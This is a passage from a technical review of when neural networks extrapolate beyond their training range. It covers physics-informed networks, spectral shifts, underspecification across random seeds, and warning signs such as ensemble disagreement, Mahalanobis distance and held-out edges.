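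Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023) asked whether larger PINNs extrapolate better in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. In the first version of the study, they trained tanh networks with four layers of 50 units on times from 0 to 0.5 and tested them up to time 1. They did this for the Burgers equation (a steepening wave), the Allen–Cahn equation (separating phases), a diffusion equation and a diffusion–reaction equation. A later version used five layers of 64 units and added more equations.

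All the networks fitted the training range closely, but on all four equations the relative error (the error divided by the size of the true solution) grew exponentially as soon as t passed 0.5. On the diffusion–reaction equation, the network's solution was still almost correct at t = 1, while the errors on the Burgers and Allen–Cahn equations became much larger.

Fesser and colleagues then varied the number of layers, units, training points and training steps, and replaced tanh with sine. Once a network's error inside the training range was close to zero, none of these changes noticeably affected its extrapolation error. They show size comparisons only for Burgers and Allen–Cahn, the two equations on which extrapolation was already poor. On a diffusion–reaction equation with many frequencies, they needed larger networks to extrapolate well, perhaps because smaller ones could not fit the training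 range.

In another comparison, they fed the inputs through sine and cosine features designed to help networks learn high frequencies. The relative error on the Burgers equation was 0.53 without these features and between 0.54 and 0.80 with them. The two versions of the paper give the same figures, but one labels the activation as tanh and the other as sine.

A related study asks how far beyond the range a PINN remains accurate. In Bonfanti, Santana and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization of PINNs outside the training domain*, the basic example is the equation u″ = f on an interval, with the solution

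u(x) = Σ sin(2kx)/(2k), with k running from 1 to 5.

The network has two layers of 50 tanh units. When trained on the whole interval, it also matched the solution's second, third and fourth derivatives closely. By Taylor's theorem, a network with accurate derivatives at the edge of its training range should stay accurate for a short distance beyond it.

Bonfanti and colleagues define a "generalization level" to compare widths, depths, numbers of collocation points and training domain sizes. For each trained network, they find the largest region outside the training domain in which the error stays below a limit ε, and divide its size by that of the training domain. The level is the smallest such ratio among the networks trained with the same settings.

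This measure can lead to a different conclusion than an average error. A larger network might stay accurate slightly longer and so reach a higher level, while its average error up to t = 1 barely changes because the large errors near the end account for most of the average. The level also depends on the worst run, so a fair comparison needs the same number of runs for every setting.

### What changed the error instead

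Fesser and colleagues explain the differences between equations by changes in the solution's frequencies. At any one time, the solution is a curve in space, and the amplitudes of the waves in its Fourier series form its spectrum. In their diffusion equation the solution is e^(−t) sin πx, so the single wave shrinks but keeps its frequency. The Burgers equation,

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²,

starts from u = −sin πx. The product u ∂u/∂x is then (π/2) sin 2πx, so a wave of twice the original frequency appears immediately. Fesser and colleagues call such changes spectral shifts.

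They measure a shift by dividing each spectrum by its total, so that overall shrinking does not count, and adding up the differences between the two cumulative spectra. If all the amplitude is at frequency 1 and half of it later moves to frequency 2, the distance is 0.5. They trained PINNs on 50 versions of the Burgers equation and 50 of Allen–Cahn, and larger shifts went with larger extrapolation errors. High frequencies alone did little to worsen extrapolation. Networks extrapolated well on a solution with 20 frequencies whose relative amplitudes stayed the same.

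They then tried transfer learning, which means training a network on related tasks before the target task. They trained PINNs on Burgers equations with three viscosities ν, froze all layers except the last, and trained the last layer on a fourth viscosity using only times up to 0.5. They did the same with other equations. The table gives the relative errors outside the training range, averaged over 15 runs. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

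| Equation | Spectral shift? | No pre-training | Pre-training inside the range only | Pre-training on all times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | yes | 0.383 | 0.189 | 0.072 |
| Schrödinger, real part | yes | 0.944 | 0.630 | 0.423 |
| Schrödinger, imaginary part | yes | 4.276 | 2.963 | 2.074 |
| Diffusion–reaction | no | 0.038 | 0.051 | 0.043 |
| Beltrami flow, one velocity component | no | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.008 |

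Fesser and colleagues report the largest reduction in error, 82%, for networks pre-trained on the related equations over all times up to 1, so those networks had already seen similar solutions at the test times. When the pre-training stopped at 0.5, the error still fell by 51%, which is better evidence of improved extrapolation. On the imaginary part of the Schrödinger solution, even the best pre-trained networks did worse than predicting zero.

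Spectral shifts may not be the cause of the failures, because the equations without a shift also have solutions that depend on time in a very simple way. For the diffusion–reaction equation, the time dependence is e^(−t), and a quadratic that matches e^(−t) in value, slope and curvature at t = 0.5 is only 3% too high at t = 1. A smooth network could therefore continue such a solution fairly well without learning anything general about the equation.

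Another experiment by Fesser and colleagues fits this explanation better. They made the solution decay like e^(−Mt), and a larger M raised the extrapolation error even though the spectrum did not shift. With M = 5.5, the same quadratic continuation would be about 32 times too high at t = 1. Part of the increase comes from the error measure, because the relative error divides by the size of the solution, which shrinks 16-fold between t = 0.5 and t = 1. Kumar's PINN also failed on an oscillator, which has no spatial spectrum that could shift.

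The training method can also affect extrapolation. Fesser and colleagues tested dynamic pulling, which adjusts the gradient steps to make the equation part of the loss fall more steadily. Its inventors had reported better extrapolation. On Burgers' equation, the average extrapolation error was considerably higher over 77 runs with dynamic pulling than over 60 without it, but several runs with it had lower error than every run without it. The runs within each group differed only in their random seed, so comparing two network sizes using a few runs could easily be misleading.

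### Sweeps over ordinary networks

Xu and colleagues found straight-line continuation in ReLU networks of every size they tried. Their appendix covers more than 2,000 combinations of task and settings, with one or three hidden layers, widths of 64, 128 and 512, and different learning rates, batch sizes and starting weights. For each combination, they fitted straight lines to the network's output along 5,000 random directions, and more than 96% of the fits had an R² above 0.99.

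The slope of the line was less reliable. For each of the targets |x| and |x₁| + |x₂|, a ReLU network extrapolated correctly with one group of settings but not with another. Xu and colleagues changed several settings at once, so these examples do not show whether width or depth was responsible.

Depth did matter in their networks with the activation z², where one hidden layer extrapolated quadratic targets and three did not. Width has no such effect, because one hidden layer computes

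f(x) = β + Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)²,

which is a quadratic function however many units there are. Once the layer has enough units to represent every quadratic, extra width adds no new functions.

With one input, the degree-eight polynomial that three hidden layers can produce has only nine coefficients, and Xu and colleagues used 20,000 noise-free examples, so an exact fit would have given the correct function everywhere. Training leaves a small error, however, and depth determines how much that error can grow. Suppose the network differs from the target by at most 10⁻⁶ between −1 and 1. Outside that interval, the difference can be at most 10⁻⁶ · |Tₙ(x)|, where n is the degree of the network and Tₙ is the Chebyshev polynomial of that degree. At x = 5, the edge of their test range, the target x² is 25. The difference there can be at most 10⁻⁶ · T₂(5) = 0.00005 for a quadratic network, but it can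 reach 10⁻⁶ · T₈(5) = 46 for a network of degree eight.

### Why the findings differ, and how to test the reasons

Fesser and colleagues found no effect of depth when in-range error was nearly zero, but depth has a large effect in the quadratic networks. The activation explains much of this difference. Adding layers of z² units raises the degree of the polynomial, so a small error can grow faster outside the range, while the output of a deeper tanh network still levels off.

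The target also matters. Nothing in a tanh PINN's design makes it continue a Burgers solution correctly, so making it larger may only replace one wrong continuation with another. A ReLU network can continue |x| exactly if it learns the right slopes, which depends on the training settings. This would explain why settings mattered on |x| but not on Burgers.

The starting weights may explain why the PINN experiments show no sign of the exponential growth that Poole and colleagues derived. Fesser and colleagues used Xavier starting weights, which put their networks near the border between order and chaos. Even with σ_w = 2, three extra layers would multiply a small difference by only about 1.6, so an experiment with a few layers and ordinary starting weights is a weak test of what depth does in the chaotic region.

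More recent work on network size does not necessarily address extrapolation. In *Hyperparameter selection for equation learning with biologically-informed neural networks*, Lavery, Cochrane and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different sizes to recover unknown terms in equations for how cell populations spread and grow. They recommend small networks for the unknown terms and a much wider one for the population density. One of their tests checks whether the learned terms stop changing as the networks grow, with three random seeds for each setting. They apply it only over the range of densities in the data, since they do not aim to extrapolate.

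The same test outside the training range would help settle the question. Researchers could train tanh networks with, say, one, two, four and eight hidden layers at several widths, initialised with σ_w = 0.5, 1 or 2. They would stop each run at the same in-range error and discard settings that never reached it. With at least 30 seeds per setting, they could compare the average error and the spread between runs at several distances from the data. If only the starting weights matter, networks with the same σ_w should behave alike at every depth. If depth amplifies differences as it does in random networks, the spread should grow with depth at σ_w = 2 but not at 0.5.

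The choice of targets could also test whether spectral shifts explain the failures. The solution e^(−t) sin πx has a fixed spectrum and a simple time course. The function cos(20t) sin πx also has one fixed spatial frequency, but it oscillates quickly in time. If spectral shifts cause the failures, PINNs should extrapolate both well. If the time course matters more, they should fail on the second, as Kumar's network did on the oscillator.

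## Can training or validation loss predict the error outside the range?

Physics-informed networks can fit their training range almost perfectly and still be inaccurate just beyond it, so a low loss does not guarantee a small extrapolation error. The loss could still help predict that error if networks with lower losses usually had smaller errors outside the range. Anyone who picks the model with the lowest validation loss and then uses it under new conditions assumes that this pattern holds.

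### What the loss can bound

The validation loss estimates the average loss over the training distribution. Call the density of that distribution p(x), and let q(x) be the density of the inputs on which someone will use the network. If q(x) is never more than W times p(x), then

∫ ℓ(x) q(x) dx ≤ W ∫ ℓ(x) p(x) dx,

where ℓ(x) is the network's loss at x. Suppose the settlement readings are spread evenly over years 0 to 2, and an engineer wants predictions only for years 1 to 2. Then W = 2, and the average loss there is at most twice the average loss over the whole range. For years 2 to 10, p is zero and q is not, so no W exists and the loss gives no bound. The hand-built networks with hidden steps showed that two models with equal losses can then differ by any amount.

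In the settlement experiment, the sigmoid network had the lowest error and the ReLU network the highest, both inside and outside the training range, so ranking the three networks by their error inside the range would have correctly predicted their ranking outside it. But the same ranking would have been wrong for the alternative settlement curve with c = 3, which gives the same readings up to year 2 and then climbs steeply.

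Teney and colleagues mainly conclude that performance inside the training range cannot identify the best model outside it without a further assumption. They also try to measure how much freedom a dataset leaves in the choice of network. Among all networks of a given design, they look for the largest set whose members have low training and validation losses but give different answers from one another on nearly every input outside the range. They define the degree of underspecification as the volume of this set divided by the volume of all possible weight settings. As printed, the definition fails for the two-class tasks it covers. With only two possible answers, at least two of any three networks agree on each input, so three networks cannot all disagree with one another nearly everywhere, and the set has at most two members and zero volume. In practice, Teney and colleagues count how many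 clearly different networks they can train, which avoids the problem, and their main conclusion doesn't depend on the formula.

Knowing the right equation may not be enough of an assumption. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, show this with a standard model of an epidemic. If S people out of N can still catch the disease and I people are infected, then

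dI/dt = βIS/N − I/D,

where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, S is almost equal to N, so infections grow like e^((β − 1/D)t). Early data therefore determine β − 1/D but not β and D separately.

The share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD. In a city of one million people with 10 initial infections and a growth rate of 0.1 per day, D = 2 and β = 0.6 give about 200 people infected after 30 days and a peak of 1.5% of the population. D = 20 and β = 0.15 also give about 200 people infected after 30 days, but a peak of 30%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted both constants by gradient descent, the starting value of D determined which forecast they got. Epidemiologists avoid the problem by using outside information, such as measurements of how long patients remain infectious.

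### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Examples like these show that differences can occur, but not how large they usually are. To measure them, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same design many times with different random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection. For the BiT copies, they varied the distribution of the starting weights as well as the seed. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

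| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of which copies would do well on the corrupted ones. The extra variation was much smaller on ObjectNet. The table also shows that pixelation lowered every ResNet-50 copy's accuracy by roughly 50 points or more, while the choice of seed typically changed it by two or three.

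D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on test sentences like those in the training data, where a sentence often follows from another if the two share many words. Scores varied much more on the HANS test, which removes that pattern. The rank correlation between ordinary scores and HANS scores was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. Ordinary scores correlated more strongly with scores on misspelled sentences, with rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.43. McCoy and others had already found that HANS scores depend on the random seed used for fine-tuning, and D'Amour and colleagues showed that the seed used for the original training matters too.

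A smaller medical experiment had a similar result. Ten networks learned to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs taken with four types of camera. Their performance varied more on a fifth type, although that test had only 287 images. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the fifth.

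In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) ask how variation between seeds affects comparisons between two methods. They add the seed variances δ_A² and δ_B² to the usual squared standard error of the difference. They take 0.01 as a typical standard deviation between runs, based on earlier medical imaging studies where it ranged from 0.002 to 0.024.

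Even an unlimited number of test cases would then leave a standard error of √(0.01² + 0.01²) = 0.014 in the difference between two trained networks. If one network beat the other by one percentage point, there would be a 24% chance that its method was no better on average. The lead would have to be 2.3 points to lower this chance to 5%, and larger with a realistic number of test cases. These results come from a simulation, and the studies behind it had only 16 to 188 test cases. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger test sets.

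### When better inside does mean better outside

The image results also contain evidence that the loss can predict error outside the range. BiT was about 10 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images and more accurate on every altered set, by 26 to 42 points on four of the five. D'Amour and colleagues cite several studies in which robustness improved closely in line with ordinary accuracy as models and their training sets grew.

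This fits with the weak correlations between seeds. Suppose that

accuracy outside = a + b · (accuracy inside) + e,

where e is a random difference with standard deviation τ. If accuracy inside has standard deviation σ across the models, the correlation between the two accuracies is

bσ / √(b²σ² + τ²).

With b = 1 and τ = 2.4 points, as on the pixelated images, the correlation is 0.04 for copies that differ only by seed (σ = 0.1) and 0.97 for a collection of models with σ = 10. The relationship is the same in both cases, but the copies perform too similarly inside the range for it to show. On image tasks like these, validation loss can help reject a much weaker model, but it is a poor way to choose between models that are nearly equal.

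*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found less variation between runs than one might expect from the seed experiments. It assembled ten datasets in which the test data come from sources such as new hospitals, wildlife cameras, countries or software projects. For eight of them, it reports an average standard deviation between runs of 2.0 points inside and 2.6 points outside. It left out the other two because their outside scores depend on small groups and therefore vary more. The entries in the paper's table average 2.1 and 2.2 (counting a correlation of 0.06 as six points), so the gap is smaller than the reported one. However, some of the entries are based on only three runs.

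Koh and colleagues suggest that their design may have reduced the variation. They combined data from several sources in each training set and selected models using validation data from a separate source. A network trained on data from several hospitals can rely less on features peculiar to one of them.

The score inside the training distribution may not predict the score outside it, even when variation is similar inside and outside. Networks that detected tumours in tissue slides scored 93.2% on slides from familiar hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a new one. Networks that completed computer code scored 75.4% on familiar projects and 67.9% on new ones. Tumour detection looked much easier than code completion inside the training distribution but was only slightly easier outside it.

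### Leaving a numerical range

In most of these tests, the source or style of the data changed, but the rule connecting inputs to answers did not. A dog photographed with a new camera still has the ears and muzzle that the network learned to recognise in other photographs. A network that recognises those features more reliably is likely to do better on photographs from both the old and new cameras. The settlement record is different because nothing in it shows how the soil behaves in year 10.

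Lower losses are a less dependable guide to the error outside the range on numerical tasks. In the protein test described earlier, XGBoost had the highest R² inside the range and the lowest outside. Hsieh chose the number of units in his networks by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the data and computes the validation loss on the rest. His networks still did poorly on outlying inputs, and on some datasets a few of his 200 repetitions gave very large errors.

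Rocha and colleagues tested this on the target sin(x² + y²), which they call a radial chirp. They trained networks on 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin and tested them at distances between 2.2 and 4. Networks with sine activations reached training losses between 0.0000025 and 0.000046, compared with 0.00029 for ReLU. Their test errors were between 1.10 and 1.31, compared with 2.33 for ReLU.

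Rocha and colleagues conclude that the lower loss brought no corresponding gain. That is fair about the size of the gain, since the loss fell by a factor of between 6 and 116 and the error only by about half. Still, the design with the lower loss also had the lower error. Among the sine networks, however, the one with the lowest training loss was one of the worst extrapolators. None of these networks was useful at the new distances, because always predicting zero would have given an error below 0.7.

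The loss predicts the error outside the range better when both the target and the model belong to a small family of functions. For the quadratic networks described earlier, a small error inside the range puts a tight bound on the error outside it. The bound is much looser for networks of degree eight, and there is no bound for tanh networks with no limit on their weights.

Rocha and colleagues also searched for a formula for the chirp from a fixed list of operations. With the sine on the list, the search recovered sin(x² + y²) with a mean squared error of about 10⁻³², which is zero apart from rounding. When they removed the sine, the best formula had an error of 0.022. On data without noise, an error that large is a clear sign that the list lacks a needed operation. Noise weakens the test because an incorrect formula may fit as well as the data allow.

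### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task with different seeds. If their predictions for an input differ widely, the user treats the answer as unreliable. The method needs no labels for the new inputs.

Ensemble disagreement covers only part of the error. For M networks f₁, …, f_M with average f̄ and a target g,

(1/M) Σ (fₖ − g)² = (f̄ − g)² + (1/M) Σ (fₖ − f̄)².

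The last term is the disagreement, which we can compute without knowing g. The term before it is the error the networks share, and we can't infer its size from the disagreement.

In neural tangent kernel theory, the predictions of very wide networks vary between seeds only through the term f₀(x) − Θ(x, X)K⁻¹f₀(X), which does not contain the training targets y. An ensemble of such networks trained on measurements from the same times t would therefore disagree by the same amount about year 10 whether the ground had sunk, risen or stayed level. In networks of ordinary width, the kernel changes during training, so the targets can have some influence on the disagreement.

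On photographs, ensemble disagreement can nevertheless be a good forecast. D'Amour and colleagues report how often two copies of the same network gave different answers, which we can compare with how often the copies were wrong:

| Network and test images | Wrong | Two copies disagree | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% | 0.69 |
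| BiT, ordinary ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% | 0.46 |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% | 0.53 |

The ratio changes little from one test set to the other. Applying the ratio from ordinary images to the disagreement on ObjectNet gives forecast error rates of 77% and 55%, close to the actual 74% and 48%. Two networks and one new test set are not much evidence, but the forecast is far better than assuming the error stays the same.

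Ensembles did much worse on the numerical targets of Rocha and colleagues. Six networks trained on the chirp had an error of about 4.3 at the new distances, and their disagreement was only about a quarter of that. On the target 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, the ratio of disagreement to error fell to 0.09. The ReLU networks all continued in straight lines in much the same direction, so they made similar errors and disagreed little.

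Another ensemble trained on the same target had the symmetry built in, because its networks received only r. At angles missing from the training data, its error stayed at about 0.05, and the disagreement among its networks slightly overestimated that error. At new distances, its error rose to 4.88, twice that of the ordinary ensemble, and the disagreement was again not a reliable sign of the error.

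### Distance from the data

A second warning sign depends only on the inputs. Hsieh used the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)],

where μ is the mean of the training inputs and C is their covariance matrix. With one input, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also takes account of the usual relationships between them. If two rivers normally rise together, a day when one is high and the other low gets a large distance even though neither level is extreme.

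Hsieh treated a test input as outlying if its distance exceeded that of 99% of the training inputs and it lay further from the centre of the data than its nearest training neighbour. Depending on the dataset, 0.6% to 13% of test inputs exceeded the 99% limit. He used these criteria to form the two groups in his comparison with linear regression. Hsieh also suggests reporting that no reliable prediction is available for outlying inputs, instead of replacing the network's answer.

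The Mahalanobis distance can miss gaps in the data. If settlement readings cover only years 0 to 1 and years 2 to 3, the mean is 1.5 years, in the middle of the gap, so a prediction there has a distance of zero. The distance to the nearest training input would show the gap. Neither distance depends on the target, so neither distinguishes a straight line, which a ReLU network may continue correctly, from a wave, which it cannot.

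The chirp shows how far distance from the data can differ from what the data determine. Write u = x² + y². The training points have values of u from 1 to 4.84, and the distant queries have values from 4.84 to 16. The sine repeats every 2π, so anyone who knows this period can answer a query if subtracting a multiple of 2π brings u back between 1 and 4.84. This works in two bands:

| Distance from the origin | u | Determined by the data and the period? |
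|---|---|---|
| 2.20 to 2.70 | 4.84 to 7.28 | no |
| 2.70 to 3.34 | 7.28 to 11.12 | yes |
| 3.34 to 3.68 | 11.12 to 13.57 | no |
| 3.68 to 4.00 | 13.57 to 16 | yes |

The determined bands contained 56.3% of the queries. The mean distance from these queries to the nearest training point was 1.16, compared with 0.82 for the others. If we pick one determined and one undetermined query at random, the determined one is further away 69% of the time and has the larger ensemble disagreement 67% of the time. Both warning signs, distance and disagreement, therefore rank the queries backwards for finding those that the data leave undetermined.

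They do not rank the two groups of queries in the wrong order when used to predict the networks' own errors. The ensemble's error was 4.43 on the determined queries and 4.21 on the others, so a user would be right to distrust the networks on both. Ignoring an answer that the data determine is a mistake only if the user has a model that can find it.

The 56.3% also depends on how much of the rule we assume. The sine has a mirror symmetry, sin(π − u) = sin u, which together with the period brings every query back into the training range. For example, u = 5 becomes π − 5 + 2π = 4.42. The data determine none of the distant answers if we assume nothing about the target, 56.3% of them if we assume the period, and all of them if we also assume the symmetry. This supports Rocha and colleagues' broader argument that we cannot say what the data leave undetermined without saying which functions we consider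 possible.

### Holding out the edge of the range

A third method tests extrapolation on a small scale. The user removes the data nearest the edge of the range, trains the network on the rest and measures its error on the removed data. Unlike disagreement and distance, this method compares predictions with known answers for inputs outside the reduced range.

For example, the best straight line through the noise-free settlement curve from year 0 to year 1.5 is off by about 1.4 mm on average over that period, but by 6.6 mm from year 1.5 to year 2. An ordinary validation set drawn from the first 1.5 years would not reveal this increase, but the held-out readings from after year 1.5 would, despite their 2 mm of noise.

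The method fails when a wrong continuation stays accurate for a while. The hyperbola

S = 172.9t/(t + 3.40)

is within 0.2 mm of the true curve up to year 1.5 and within 1 mm up to year 2, so it would pass the same test. By year 10 it is 30 mm too high. A test half a year beyond the data cannot guarantee a forecast eight years beyond them. Holding out a longer stretch makes the test harder to pass by accident, but it also removes the readings that say most about where the curve is heading. After the test, the user can retrain on all the data, but the retrained network may continue differently from the one that passed.

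When the source of the data changes, the equivalent is to hold out whole sources. Koh and colleagues chose their models using data from hospitals, cameras or users that appeared in neither the training set nor the test set. These models did at least as well in the final test as models chosen by ordinary validation. On DomainBed, another collection of datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary validation chose better models than holding out sources did. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of sources may explain the difference. DomainBed has only a few, and they can be as different as cartoons and photographs, so a model's performance on one is a weaker guide to its performance on the next.

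### Experiments that would settle the question

How well the loss predicts extrapolation error in practice depends on which targets people meet. Testing this requires a large collection of measured records, such as river flows, soil settlements and material strengths. More invented targets would not settle the question, because for any target on which the prediction succeeds, we can construct another with the same training data on which it fails.

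Researchers could cut each record at several points and train networks of different designs on the part before each cut, with at least 30 seeds per design. They could then compute the rank correlation between validation loss and error at several distances beyond the cut, separately for seeds of one design and for different designs. If the pattern seen on photographs also holds for numerical ranges, the correlation should be high across designs and low across seeds. If it falls towards zero with distance even across designs, validation loss is useful for predicting error only near the edge of the training range.

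The same runs would also test the alternatives to validation loss. For each record, the researchers could estimate the later error separately from the ensemble's disagreement, the distance from the data and the error on a held-out edge, then compare these estimates with the one from validation loss. The records should include some that level off and some that keep rising, so that the test doesn't favour either kind of tail overall.

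Today's language models need a separate test, because results from 2020 on BERT, which at 340 million parameters is small by current standards, cannot show how much seeds matter in them. Fully training a current model many times would be very expensive, but fine-tuning one many times would not. A study could fine-tune copies of such a model with different seeds on arithmetic or forecasting problems whose numbers fall in a fixed range, then compare the copies on larger numbers. Those larger numbers would also have to lie outside the range of similar problems in the original training data, or the study would not test extrapolation.
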